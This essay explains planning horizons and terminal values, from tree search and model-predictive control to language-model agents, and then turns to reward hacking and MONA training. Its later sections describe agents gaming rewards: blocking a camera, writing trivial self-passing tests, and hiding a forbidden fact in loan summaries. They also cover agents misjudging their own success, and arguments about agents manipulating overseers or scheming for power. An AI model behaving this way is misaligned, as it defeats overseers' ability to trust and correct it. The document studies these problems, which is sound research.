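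Nguyen and Ramanujan prove that UCT's choices become random guesses in such games if the exploration constant is at least √(N³ / (2 ln N)), where N is the number of positions searched. For 10,000 positions, that threshold is about 233,000, but much lower constants were often enough in the experiments.

The games are artificial, but high critical rates are common in chess, where 40% to 50% of the positions Nguyen and Ramanujan sampled had rates above 0.9. But the rate in chess varies from position to position, and they leave open whether UCT gets worse with more search in real games.

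### Learning from the search

A long search can lead to a good action without improving the learned terminal value. *How to Combine Tree-Search Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Efroni, Dalal and colleagues, 2019) shows that a common way of updating that value can make it worse.

Suppose γ = 0.9 and the planner looks two steps ahead. It can take a reward of 1.9 now and nothing afterwards, or a reward of 1 at every step forever, which is worth 10. It values every state at 0 except the one it reaches by taking the 1.9, which it wrongly values at −10. From that state, the planner can move to another state, which it correctly values at 0.

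Over two steps, both options earn 1.9 and end in states valued at 0, so the planner may choose the one that gives 1.9 on the first step. The common update adds this reward to the discounted old estimate for the next state, which gives 1.9 + 0.9 × (−10) = −7.1. The true value of the starting state is 10, so the error grows from 10 to 17.1.

But the search has already found that the next state is worth 0. Using that value in the update gives 1.9 and reduces the error to 8.1. In general, if the update follows the planner for m steps before using an old estimate, it can multiply the largest error by γ^m + γ^H, which may be above 1. Efroni and colleagues prove that repeated updates using the search's values shrink the error by a factor of γ^H each time, apart from any new errors in the search or the updates.

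In their grid-world experiments, the common update needed up to about ten times as many simulated steps to converge. The gap narrowed when the update followed the planner for more steps. Jordana and colleagues' training method for the robot arm already used the search result in its targets.

### Correcting a wrong model through the costs

A planner with a wrong model can still act optimally if its costs correct for the error. Bahari Kordabad, Zanon and Gros, in *Equivalence of Optimality Criteria for Markov Decision Process and Model Predictive Control*, prove this for any horizon. They use the optimal cost-to-go V* as the terminal cost and replace the stage cost with

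Q*(s, a) − (the model's expected value of V* at the next state)

where Q*(s, a) is the true total cost of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. When the planner adds up these costs along a simulated plan, the V* terms for intermediate states cancel. What remains is Q* for the first action plus a penalty for each later action that isn't optimal in the state where the model places it. The optimal policy makes all of these as small as possible, even if the model predicts the wrong states. The proof requires V* to have a finite expected value along the model's predictions.

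In the doubling system, suppose the planner uses the incorrect model x⁺ = x + u, in which the state stays the same without control. A one-step planner with the correct terminal cost, 4.236x², then chooses u = −0.809x. The real state grows by a factor of 1.19 at each step, so the system is unstable despite the correct terminal cost.

Raising the terminal cost doesn't solve this. Even an infinitely high p gives only u = −x, which leaves the real state where it is. The theorem instead adds the difference between the true costs-to-go of the real and predicted next states to the stage cost:

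x² + u² + 4.236 [ (2x + u)² − (x + u)² ]

With this correction, the planner chooses u = −1.618x, and the state shrinks by the optimal factor of 0.382.

The designer would need V* and the real dynamics to calculate the correction exactly, and could then find the best action without the wrong model. Bahari Kordabad and colleagues therefore propose adding adjustable parameters to the stage cost, terminal cost, model and constraints, and tuning them by reinforcement learning on the real system. The planner can still enforce limits on its actions, though with an imperfect model it may have to treat limits on the state as penalties instead of hard constraints. The result depends on how well the chosen functions can represent the correction and on whether training finds good parameters. Because the correction depends on both the model and the real system, a change in either can require further tuning.

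## What stands in for the future when a language model agent plans?

Like the models solving mathematics problems, an agent built on a language model often receives its only reward at the end of the task, for example when a repaired program passes its tests. To tell good steps from bad ones before then, the agent must rely on a score for the next step, a rating of imagined outcomes, or preferences that the model acquired in training, depending on the design.

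### Three designs

Suppose an agent in a simulated house has to look at a CD under a desk lamp. It is standing at a garbage can and has just seen the CD inside.

The simplest kind of agent picks whichever action looks most sensible now. ReAct, a widely used method in which the model alternates between written reasoning and actions, works this way. If û(s, a) is the score of action a in state s, the agent takes the action with the highest score without simulating any outcomes. This is optimal if the highest-scoring action always has the highest true value, Q*(s, a), but the method doesn't ensure that it does.

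Other agents use the language model to predict the result of each candidate action, then to score each prediction. For example, one call describes the house after the agent has taken the CD, another describes it after the agent has walked to the desk, and a further call rates each description. This is receding-horizon planning with the rating as the terminal value.

Developers can also train the model with reinforcement learning on whole tasks, which makes actions from successful runs more probable and actions from failed runs less probable. The trained agent simply produces its next action, as a ReAct agent does, but the probability of each action depends on how earlier tasks ended. The estimate of future outcomes is implicit in the policy, and the agent never writes it down as a number.

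In an idealised case, we can recover part of that number from the policy. Suppose training maximises the final result plus β times a bonus for varied choices, like the one in TD-MPC2. The best policy then chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(Q(s,a)/β), where Q includes later bonuses. If the agent takes the CD 90% of the time and walks away 10% of the time, taking it is worth β ln 9 (about 2.2β) more than walking away. Adding the same amount to both values would leave the probabilities unchanged, so we can recover the differences between actions that a planner needs, but not the agent's overall chance of success.

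### Traps at the first step

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* that choosing by plausibility is unreliable on long tasks, however good the reasoning at each step. They tested agents on questions about a knowledge graph, a network that links people, films, places and other entities. To find the country where a film's director was born, for example, an agent follows one link from the film to the director and another from the director to the country. The researchers gave the agent a part of the graph that always contained a path to the answer, so it could not fail for lack of information.

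The paper compares four ways of choosing links. The single-step agent follows the link with the best score. Beam search keeps the eight partial paths with the highest total scores. Lookahead tries every link, continues each path for one more step, and adds up the scores. FLARE, the paper's own method, uses Monte Carlo tree search to run 16 simulations of up to three steps each. A language model scores whole paths by comparing them with one another, and the agent takes one step before planning again.

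The table shows the percentage of correct answers on three sets of questions, averaged over four language models and two agent frameworks. The last two columns come from a separate analysis of the agents' mistakes.

| Method | CWQ | WebQSP | GrailQA | Fell for a trap at the first step | Recovered after first error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 59.8 | 78.2 | 76.5 | 55.6% | 5.4% |
| Beam search | 63.3 | 81.8 | 79.0 | 71.9% | 11.4% |
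| Lookahead | 66.5 | 84.7 | 81.6 | 23.6% | 22.4% |
| FLARE | 71.8 | 89.9 | 87.8 | 17.8% | 29.7% |

A trap is a link that has one of the best local scores but leads somewhere much worse than another available link would, such as a region with no path to the answer. Because traps are defined partly by their high local scores, an agent that follows those scores will choose many of them, which partly explains the high trap rates for single-step and beam search.

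Wang and colleagues also forced the agent's first action. When they forced a trap, every method failed, which is unsurprising if the trap made the answer unreachable. When they forced a correct first step, all the methods did about equally well. The second result is stronger evidence, because it means most of the difference between the methods came from the first choice. However, most WebQSP questions need only one or two steps and most CWQ questions need two to four, so few decisions remain after the first.

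With FLARE, Llama 3.1 8B beat the much larger GPT-4o, which chose one step at a time, in five of six comparisons and lost the sixth by 0.1 points. FLARE differs from plain lookahead in both scoring and search, so the table doesn't show how much each contributes. The gain of 5 to 7 points from single-step choice to plain lookahead is a cleaner measure of the value of looking ahead. FLARE's three simulated steps often reach the answer, so these questions barely test how well it estimates value beyond its horizon.

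### What the propositions prove

Wang and colleagues also prove that choosing actions by step scores can be arbitrarily bad. For any two actions with different scores, there is a problem in which the higher-scoring action leads to no reward and the other leads to a reward of M at the next step, however large M is. A wider beam doesn't help in the worst case. If the beam keeps eight paths, the problem can include nine worthless actions that all score higher than the good one. PRM-guided search can lose good partial solutions in a similar way.

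A planner that simulates both rewards solves the first problem. Wang and colleagues call this one-step lookahead, but in their proof they count the reward for the candidate action and the next reward, so the planner needs a horizon of two as defined here.

Another proposition shows that longer lookahead can fail as well. Let H be the planner's horizon, as before, and T the number of steps in the whole task. (Wang and colleagues write k and H for these.) Suppose the task is a series of forks. At each fork the agent chooses between a good path and a decoy, and neither pays anything for H steps. At step H + 1 the good path pays R_max and the decoy pays nothing, and both lead to the next fork. The planner's simulation stops one step before the payment, so the two paths tie at zero. If a misleading step score breaks the tie in favour of the decoy every time, the planner loses

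R_max × ⌊(T − 1) / (H + 1)⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. In a task of 41 steps, a planner with a horizon of three misses ten payments. In a task built to defeat a horizon of nine, it misses four.

The result depends on the proposition counting everything after the horizon as zero. If a terminal value function instead rated the good path's endpoint even slightly above the decoy's, the planner would collect every payment with a horizon of only one. A planner that chose at random between tied paths would collect half of them on average.

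These are all worst-case results, and none assumes that the step score carries any information about the future. In each proof, the score is fixed first, and then a problem is constructed in which that score is misleading. The proofs show that such a score can't guarantee good results, but they don't measure how misleading a real language model's scores are. A model may rate a step as plausible partly because similar steps led to success in its training text, and reinforcement learning on whole tasks strengthens this connection. The experiments are better evidence of how misleading real scores are, but the diagnosis of early errors used Llama 3.1 8B, in a setting where the agent had exact information about where each action would lead.

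### Imagined web pages

On a real website, an agent can't be sure what a click will do, and it can't place an order to find out and then undo it. *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces WebDreamer, which simulates actions before taking one. A language model proposes several actions and describes how the page would change after each one. GPT-4o then rates each imagined future as complete (1), on track (0.5) or incorrect (0), and WebDreamer averages several ratings per action.

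With a horizon of one, WebDreamer completed 37% of 100 tasks on real websites, compared with 26% for an agent that acted without simulating. On copied websites where agents can safely undo their actions, WebDreamer completed 23.6% of tasks and the other agent completed 17.6%. A search that visited different pages on the copied sites instead of simulating them completed 26.2%, but took about four times as long as WebDreamer.

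Gu and colleagues then tested horizons of one, two and three steps on the 100 real-website tasks. All three did better than acting without simulation, but the two longer horizons helped less than a single step. To simulate a second step, the model also has to predict the agent's next action, and it tended to generate helpful actions that weren't available on the predicted page.

Suppose an agent looking for a computer disk can click on "Electronics" or "Office Products". After one imagined step, the first page lists disks and the second lists paper, so the ratings differ. After three steps, the model may have imagined clicking on a disk in both sections. Both futures then look on track and get the same rating, so the planner can't use the ratings to choose a click. Extra steps can hurt other planners too, because model errors accumulate, but here the errors also tend to make every plan look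 successful.

### What a simulation tells its own author

When Gu and colleagues removed the simulation and let the model rate the actions directly, most of the improvement disappeared. They concluded that predicting the next page was crucial. Chen and Chen (2026), in *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents*, point out that removing the simulation also removes the text about each action. They used a planner like WebDreamer's and changed only that text.

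The experiment used ALFWorld, a text game set in a house, where a classical planning program can calculate the shortest solution from any state. At each of 1,590 decisions, a model scored four candidate actions, one of which was impossible. The table shows how often the model gave the best action the highest score.

| Text supplied with each action | Llama 8B | Qwen 27B | Gemma 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
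| None | 67.7% | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| The model's own simulation | 66.5% | 85.2% | 85.3% |
| A simulation of a different action | 62.5% | 78.2% | 77.0% |
| The true outcome | 78.7% | 93.8% | 93.3% |

The models used the text, since true outcomes helped and mismatched simulations hurt, but their own simulations made almost no difference. Llama described 86% of the impossible actions as if they had worked. The larger models recognised most impossible actions, but mainly when they already gave those actions the lowest score.

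The CD example comes from this experiment. Without simulation, Llama scored the correct action, taking the CD, highest at 7.34 out of 9. It scored going to the garbage can, where the agent was already standing, at 6.82. When Llama simulated that useless move, it described arriving and finding the CD, which raised the move's score to 7.47, the new highest. In the game, the move does nothing. When given this true outcome, Llama scored the move 5.04.

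Over complete games, simulation raised Qwen's success rate from 81.3%, when it scored actions without simulating, to 90.3%, about the same as with true outcomes (88.8%). Yet when it followed a prediction that the object it needed was in a new place, the object was there only 32% of the time. A note that only repeated what the agent had last seen at each place, with no predictions, raised success to 87.3%. Chen and Chen conclude that the simulations worked mainly as reminders, which matter more as the record of past steps gets longer.

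Gemma solved 77.6% of the games by taking its own first choice at each step. Scoring lowered this to 70.9%, and adding simulation brought it back only to 76.9%. Chen and Chen tested only one-step lookahead, with models of up to 31 billion parameters.

### Facts from experience

Better information should improve both the simulation and the value at its end. *Fact-Augmented Lookahead Planning for LLM Agents* (Holt, Pouplin and colleagues, 2026) describes LWM-Planner, which collects this information from the agent's earlier attempts. After each attempt, a language model writes short facts, such as the position of a hole in the ice. The planner then simulates up to three steps ahead, subtracting a small penalty for each step, and the language model estimates the value of each endpoint directly. The model uses the collected facts in all its predictions.

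The agents played each ALFWorld task repeatedly, for 300 steps in total. Across 134 tasks, LWM-Planner earned an average total reward of 10.4, compared with 8.5 for an agent with the facts but no lookahead and 5.0 for plain ReAct. The facts therefore account for most of the improvement over ReAct. The gain from lookahead is less certain, since the 95% confidence intervals for 10.4 and 8.5 overlap. On a small grid with many holes, search without facts earned a negative return at every depth from one to five.

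The depth tests don't show whether looking further ahead helped. On one ALFWorld task, a horizon of one earned 27.0 and a horizon of three 15.3, while on another the figures were 5.5 and 21.0, and the uncertainty ranges were larger than these differences. With lookahead, LWM-Planner used about 828,000 tokens in a run, compared with 74,000 for the agent that had only the facts and 36,000 for ReAct. Given repeated attempts, ReAct eventually completed all the ALFWorld tasks and LWM-Planner completed 92%, though LWM-Planner usually needed fewer steps when it succeeded.

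### Lookahead in stronger agents

Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, removed the problem of wrong predictions by giving nine models an exact copy of the environment in which to try out actions. Each model decided when to use the copy. The tasks were two grid puzzles, navigation through rooms, and moving objects with a robot arm.

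Average success fell by 4 to 8 percentage points for six models and stayed the same for one. It rose from 47% to 48% for GPT-5 and from 41% to 43% for GPT-5-mini. GPT-5 used the copy in only 21% of its attempts, but its success rose from 77% to 89% on one grid puzzle and from 6% to 14% on the other. When Qian and colleagues required the models to simulate before acting, average success fell on every task. Many agents repeated the same actions or kept revising their plans without making progress.

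Chen and Chen's models did benefit from true outcomes, but their planner simulated every candidate, scored each one and took the best. Qian and colleagues left these steps to the agent. The tasks and models also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive, but an exact simulator is not enough if the agent has no reliable way to use the results to choose.

In *MCP-Cosmos*, Ganapavarapu and Patel (2026) compared agents that acted step by step with agents that simulated a complete plan before carrying it out. The 24 tasks required software tools from several services, and a language model judged the results. With gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, five of the six simulating agents got a higher overall score than the step-by-step agent, but none did with the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6. One part of the score measures how fully an agent did what the user asked. On that part, Sonnet scored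 66.6 when acting step by step and between 41.6 and 51.0 with simulation.

This might mean that a stronger model needs less explicit lookahead. But Ganapavarapu and Patel didn't let the simulating agents revise their plans when a real result differed from the prediction. The step-by-step agent could react to every result, and with Sonnet it made about 30 tool calls per task, compared with 8 or fewer for the others. The experiment therefore compares feedback alone with simulation alone, whereas receding-horizon planning would use both.

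None of these studies tested agents on software projects that take a person a day or more, so they don't show whether explicit lookahead still helps models that can already complete such projects.

### How well agents judge their own chances

An agent can use its own judgment as a terminal value only if it rates promising situations above hopeless ones. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) tested this on 100 programming tasks that each required changes to several files. After each attempt, the model estimated the probability that it had succeeded.

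| Model | Average estimate | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Overconfidence wouldn't mislead a planner if it raised every estimate equally, but 62% of the estimates for failed attempts were high, at 0.7 or above. If 28 of 100 attempts succeed, which is the average for these models, about 45 of the 72 failures would get a high estimate. Even if all 28 successes got one too, more than 60% of the high estimates would belong to failures. Gemini's estimates were mostly close to 100% whatever the result, so they would hardly help a planner choose between two attempts.

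The agent made these estimates after finishing the work, when it could inspect its own code. A planner has to make estimates for half-finished or imagined work, which is probably harder. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) also found overconfidence in estimates made before starting, on shorter coding tasks. This overconfidence declined steadily across the Claude models tested, but every model showed some.

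Training might improve these estimates. According to *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), earlier methods for training confidence addressed only the correctness of a single answer, not an agent's eventual success on a long task. A terminal value function has to estimate that eventual success.

### Planning explicitly or training on whole tasks

The best argument for explicit planning is that models choose much better when they are given the true outcomes of actions. In Chen and Chen's experiment, true outcomes raised accuracy by 18 to 21 points when the best action was to look somewhere new, the case where the models' own knowledge was weakest. Wang and colleagues found that lookahead improved results for every model they tested on CWQ and WebQSP. Lookahead also needs no training on the task, and it lets an agent reject an irreversible action before taking it.

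The case for training is that a policy trained on complete tasks learns from all the consequences of its actions, including late ones, so it has no horizon at which a wrong terminal value could mislead it. It also takes less compute to run. In Wang and colleagues' own ALFWorld comparison, a policy trained with reinforcement learning succeeded in 77.4% of tasks and FLARE in 77.8%, a difference of less than one task out of the 200 tested. ReAct without training or lookahead succeeded in 61.3%.

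A trained policy sees the new state after every action and can change course unless the action was irreversible, although Wang and colleagues object that it can't revise its early commitments during a task. It may also consider later steps in its written reasoning, which is why they say the trained policy in their comparison has partial lookahead.

How well each approach works probably depends on the consequences of a mistake. When a failed tool call wastes only a little time, an agent can learn the outcome by trying, and a trained policy with real feedback has little need for simulation. When a mistake is permanent, as with a submitted order, the agent has to judge the outcome beforehand. Explicit planning then has the advantage if the simulation adds information that the policy lacks, such as from an exact simulator or a stronger model. In Chen and Chen's experiment, simulations by Qwen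 raised Llama's accuracy by 5 points, while Llama's own simulations slightly lowered it.

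## Can a short horizon still serve long-run aims nobody intended?

A planner that simulates a single step can still work towards a result many steps away. In the household battery example, a one-hour planner with the correct terminal costs saved the battery's charge for a price peak that began an hour after its simulation ended. The distant result can also be one that nobody intended. If a terminal value function is learned from a reward that the agent can game, it gives high values to states that lead to gaming, and the planner steers towards those states no matter how short its horizon is.

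*Reward hacking* means getting a high reward in a way the designers would not want if they understood it. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes hacks that need only one bad action from multi-step hacks, which need at least two steps. An agent has a reason to take the first step of a multi-step hack only if something credits that step with the later reward. In a short-horizon planner, the terminal value function gives that credit.

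### Blocking the camera

One of Farquhar and colleagues' test problems is a 4×4 grid with two boxes and a hole in the bottom left corner. The designers want the agent to push exactly one box into the hole. A camera points along the bottom row and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The recorded reward is 1 for each box, minus 0.01 per move, with no discounting and at most 50 moves. The agent can block the camera's view with one box, then push both boxes into the hole and collect the reward for each.

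Suppose one box is directly above the hole and the agent is directly above that box. The other box is in the same row as the first, two columns to the right. If the agent pushes the first box in right away, it earns 0.99 and the episode ends. Blocking the camera with the other box and then delivering both takes 13 moves and earns 2 − 0.13 = 1.87.

A one-step planner compares the push with a step to the right, which is the first move towards blocking the camera. A value function learned from the recorded reward gives the cell on the right a value of 2 − 0.12 = 1.88, because 12 moves remain. An *overseer*, a person or system that judges the agent's actions, might instead see no benefit in a second box. The best plan the overseer can see from that cell is to step back and push the first box in, which is worth 1 − 0.02 = 0.98.

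| Source of the terminal value | Push the box in | Step to the right |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded reward | 0.99 + 0 = 0.99 | −0.01 + 1.88 = 1.87 |
| Overseer's forecast | 0.99 + 0 = 0.99 | −0.01 + 0.98 = 0.97 |

With the first set of values, the planner starts to block the camera, although the second reward is 12 moves beyond the end of its simulation. With the second set, it does what the designers wanted. The horizon and the immediate rewards are the same in both rows.

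A longer horizon makes the overseer's values less protective. With those values, the planner pushes the box in immediately at every horizon up to 12. At 13, the simulation includes both recorded rewards, so the planner blocks the camera.

### Training on a forecast instead of the outcome

The name MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In training, the agent receives its immediate reward plus an *approval* reward, which is the overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. It learns to choose the action that maximises

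r(s, a) + A(s, a)

where A is the approval. Later rewards have no effect on how training changes this choice. The formula is the objective of a one-step planner, with the overseer's forecast in place of the discounted terminal value.

So far, the horizon has meant the number of steps a planner simulates before it acts. MONA instead limits the training horizon, which is how far back a reward can reinforce earlier actions. TD-MPC2, for example, simulates only three steps, but the temporal-difference learning behind its critic passes rewards back over many more, so it has a short lookahead and a long training horizon. The language models in Farquhar and colleagues' experiments don't simulate anything before acting. Shortening a trained planner's lookahead would not have the same effect as MONA, because the learned values would remain and usually have more influence.

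An agent trained this way can still carry out long plans if the overseer understands why each step is useful. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the value of an expert's policy, the agent earns at least as much reward as the expert. If the approvals equal the optimal value function, the agent behaves optimally, as any one-step planner would, but only as measured by the recorded reward. An overseer who calculated approvals from the optimal values in the first row of the table would train an agent to block the camera.

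### Which later events the agent has a reason to influence

Farquhar and colleagues state the benefit as a theorem about *control incentives*. An agent has a control incentive on a quantity if it could score higher by controlling that quantity directly. When an ordinary reinforcement learning agent chooses an action, it has a control incentive on the resulting state and reward and on all later states and rewards. A MONA agent has one only on the resulting state, the immediate reward and the approval.

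The proof uses a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. An agent has a control incentive on a quantity exactly when a path of arrows leads from its action through that quantity to something that counts towards its score. For a MONA agent, later states and rewards don't count towards the score, and no arrows lead from them to anything that does.

The agent still has an incentive to influence the approval itself, for instance by making an action look more useful than it is. The theorem also requires that the approval not depend on what happens later. If the overseer waits to see the result before approving, the diagram gains an arrow from later states to the approval, and the agent again has an incentive to influence those states.

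### Writing tests and then passing them

In the main experiment with language models, an agent based on Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another language model scored each test for validity and correctness but did not assess how well the tests covered the problem. The program's reward was the share of the agent's own tests that it passed, minus 0.002 per character. Farquhar and colleagues trained on 649 problems and kept 500 for evaluation.

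The experiment used the same rewards for MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning. The only difference was that ordinary training also let the program's reward reinforce the tests written before it. The score for the tests served as the overseer's approval, because good tests are useful only for the program written later.

After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent often wrote the same trivial test ten times. When asked for a program that sorts a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. Ten copies of a correct test get full marks when the scorer judges each test separately. Returning the list unchanged also took eight fewer characters than calling Python's sorting function, which added another 0.016 to the agent's reward. Later in training, the agent's programs returned a constant.

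The MONA agent earned less of the recorded reward but did better on high-quality tests that neither agent saw in training. Farquhar and colleagues ran each method ten times with different random seeds. They confirmed that both agents tried the hack during training, so the MONA agent avoided it despite having found it.

The setting was partly artificial. Gemini could already solve such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. They believe this subtly affected what it explored and learned. The task also has only two steps, so it can't show how the method works over long sequences of actions.

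### Noisy forecasts and longer training horizons

The gridworld allows longer sequences. Farquhar and colleagues calculated the value of the intended behaviour exactly, added random noise to simulate a worse overseer, and varied the training horizon from 1 to 50 steps. With a training horizon of M steps, the agent maximises the recorded rewards for those steps plus the overseer's forecast at the end.

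With perfect forecasts and a training horizon of one, the agent never learned to block the camera. Hacking became more common as the horizon grew. With noisier forecasts, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with a lot of noise, some horizon gave good performance without hacking.

The position described earlier shows why noise is a problem at a horizon of one. The overseer's scores for the two moves differ by only 0.02. If the two forecasts have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, the worse move gets the higher score about 44% of the time. Usually this would only waste a move, but very noisy forecasts can also cause hacking. When the researchers removed the forecast, the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task, but it hacked less than it did with a very noisy forecast.

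The safe range of horizons depends on how hard the hack is. In a version with four semi-transparent boxes, the agent needed one, two or three of them to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the longer the horizon could be without the agent hacking. Designers usually won't know how many steps the easiest hack takes, so Farquhar and colleagues recommend a conservative estimate.

They also trained neural networks on the gridworld, with ten runs per method. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final rates from their published data.

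| Outcome | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked the camera and delivered both boxes | 91.5% | 0.0% |
| Delivered one box as intended | 7.7% | 99.9% |
| Failed | 0.7% | 0.1% |

In another test, Farquhar and colleagues started with a network that always hacked, and MONA training removed the behaviour. This is good evidence that MONA changes the agent's incentives, rather than only steering its exploration away from the hack.

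### When the forecast comes from real outcomes

An overseer could make better forecasts by checking actual outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in a task where a language model summarises a loan application and then decides on it from the summary alone. Using one forbidden fact about the applicant would increase the model's reward. Ordinary training taught the model to convey this fact indirectly in the summary, but MONA did not.

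The researchers then had a frozen copy of the model, which no longer learned, make a decision from each summary, and they used the reward for that decision as the approval instead. The hack came back even though the agent being trained could not coordinate with its own later decisions, because it learned to write summaries whose tone influenced the frozen model in the same way.

The frozen model's results predicted the recorded reward well, including the part that came from hacking, so an accurate forecast can be worse than a limited one. Farquhar and colleagues list ways to produce approvals, roughly from safest to least safe.

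| How the overseer judges an action | Main drawback or remaining risk |
|---|---|
| Asks whether it would help the overseer finish the task | Rules out plans the overseer couldn't carry out |
| Predicts how useful it will be if the agent continues | Misses good plans the overseer doesn't understand |
| Delegates to a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may foresee a high reward without reporting that it comes from a hack |
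| Finishes the task, in a simulator or in reality, and scores the result | The agent may steer the overseer into completing a hack |
| Lets the agent finish in a simulator and scores the result | Prevents only hacks that the simulator can't reproduce |
| Observes the agent's real results | Same incentives as ordinary training |

They expect the second option to be the right choice in many cases, and they used it in their main language-model experiments.

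Most overseers would also be much less accurate than the exact calculations in the gridworld. Heath replaced those calculations with two simple learned classifiers, one predicting whether an action would lead to the intended behaviour and the other whether it would lead to a hack. The approval was the first prediction minus the second. In the best run, the agent never hacked, but it delivered one box as intended only 11.9% of the time.

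That run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and most of Heath's settings had only one run. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack. Training with these classifiers did not produce a capable agent in that many steps, so the result gives little evidence about whether they would prevent hacking in a capable one.

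### Hacks that fit in one step, and the cost of caution

MONA does not prevent a hack that needs only one step. A MONA agent has no reason to block the camera in the gridworld, but suppose it starts with the camera already blocked, one box delivered and the other next to the hole. Pushing the second box in earns an immediate reward of 0.99, and no forecast about later steps outweighs that, so the agent pushes it in.

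In the programming task, the agent could also have hacked in one step by writing a program that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. The length penalty discourages this, because a 500-character program loses as much reward as it can gain by passing every test. More generally, Farquhar and colleagues argue that single-step hacks are often easier to detect and prevent than multi-step ones. They advise designers to keep each step small enough to evaluate accurately and too small to do unacceptable harm.

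Single-step hacking is a practical problem when chatbots are trained on one reply at a time. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes policies that learned to game a model scoring each reply. Training on whole conversations with simulated users didn't solve this. The scores kept rising, while results on a separate evaluation improved and then fell. Some tricks, such as asking several questions at once, appeared in both cases. In those experiments, the scoring model was the weak point at both training horizons.

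The other main drawback is that a MONA agent usually earns less recorded reward than one trained ordinarily, because it doesn't learn good plans that the overseer can't see the point of. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's Move 37 against Lee Sedol, which expert players at first took for a mistake. MONA would be unlikely to teach such a move, because an overseer would not have approved of it in advance.

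For these reasons, the MONA paper does not recommend the method for today's systems. It advises developers to improve monitoring first, except perhaps where even rare, disguised failures would be unacceptable and nobody trusts the monitor to catch them all. The method was developed for future systems whose strategies people can't evaluate, and even there the paper calls it possibly necessary but not sufficient.

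They also point out that a shorter training horizon does not guarantee better behaviour. In their small example, an agent that optimises one step ahead earns 91 in total, while one that optimises two steps ahead earns −91, because the path with the better second step ends badly. A short-horizon agent could similarly take the first step of a hack because that step happens to look good for other reasons.

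### Is the short training horizon what makes the agent safer?

Richard Ngo, whom Farquhar and colleagues cite as a critic, questioned the value of short-horizon training in 2020. Part of his argument is that any approval function can be turned into an ordinary reward with the same best policy. If M(s, a) is the overseer's total score for an action, the equivalent reward is

R(s, a) = M(s, a) − γ max over a′ of M(s′, a′)

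This is the Bellman equation, rearranged to give the reward.

In the gridworld position, the overseer's total score for stepping right is 0.97, and the best score available after that step is 0.98. The equivalent reward for stepping right is therefore −0.01, while the equivalent reward for pushing the box in is 0.99. An agent trained on these rewards with an unlimited horizon would do exactly what the MONA agent does. Conversely, an overseer who scores actions by their optimal long-run value gives a short-horizon learner the same incentive to make long-term plans as ordinary training would.

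The equivalence is correct, and it means the protection comes from the overseer's scores. But the training horizon still matters if designers have flawed rewards and no way to convert them. Ngo's argument changes the rewards along with the horizon. Farquhar and colleagues kept the rewards fixed in their language-model experiments, and the agent hacked them with a long training horizon but not with a short one.

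Ngo also argues that judging actions in advance is a severe handicap. Developers could train AlphaGo by rewarding wins, without knowing why a particular move was good. Approving each move would have required an overseer who understood Go better than the program did, and Ngo thinks this would have delayed AlphaGo by years or decades. Defenders of short-horizon training accept that someone has to predict the consequences. They reply that the overseer can have help, for example from AI systems that argue for and against each action. With that help, the overseer can be more capable than the agent even if no single person is.

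A capable overseer may still be open to manipulation. Ngo imagines an agent that writes a novel one paragraph at a time and an overseer who rewards paragraphs that will help make it a bestseller. The agent plans to include propaganda later in the book. To judge an early paragraph, the overseer has to predict the rest, and a detailed enough prediction of the propaganda might persuade the overseer. Ngo argues that an overseer who can't predict that much detail also can't reward plans that depend on details, such as making the right bolts for a rocket months before its assembly.

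The reply is that errors in approval are less dangerous than errors in reward. With a long training horizon, one state with a mistakenly high reward can justify any sequence of actions that reaches it. With approval, the overseer would have to misjudge many separate actions that add up to a harmful plan. An overseer who sees an agent trying to seize power to collect more berries can disapprove of that action. Ngo answers that the misjudgements need not be separate. If the agent has misled the overseer about where a plan leads, every step of the plan will look good.

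Which side of this disagreement is right depends on how overseers judge actions. If they predict the outcome and score it, a mistake about that outcome affects every action that leads to it, as an error in a learned value function does. If they judge whether an action is a sensible way to do the task, their mistakes about different actions are more likely to be unrelated. The loan experiment supports Ngo's concern about judgements based on outcomes, while the programming task shows that a narrow judgement of each step can be enough, at least over two steps.

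Both sides accept that short-horizon training can produce an agent that thinks beyond the short term. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith argues that training models to pursue long-term goals makes them more likely to develop goals that extend beyond the training episode, which could motivate them to fake good behaviour in order to gain power. His argument covers training with short episodes if the training is meant to produce long-term optimisation. MONA's approvals are meant to teach behaviour that is useful later, so the concern may apply to MONA too.

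### Learners that are less short-sighted than they look

Setting the training horizon to one step doesn't always make a learner short-sighted. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested this with a game in which an agent plays against its own previous action. Cooperating lowers the agent's current reward by half a point and raises its next reward by a full point.

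| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Always cooperating earns 0 per step and always defecting earns −0.5, so an agent that considers the future should cooperate. An agent with a discount factor of zero should defect, because defecting always earns half a point more on the current step. Cooperation in this game is therefore a sign that a supposedly short-sighted learner has picked up a long-run incentive.

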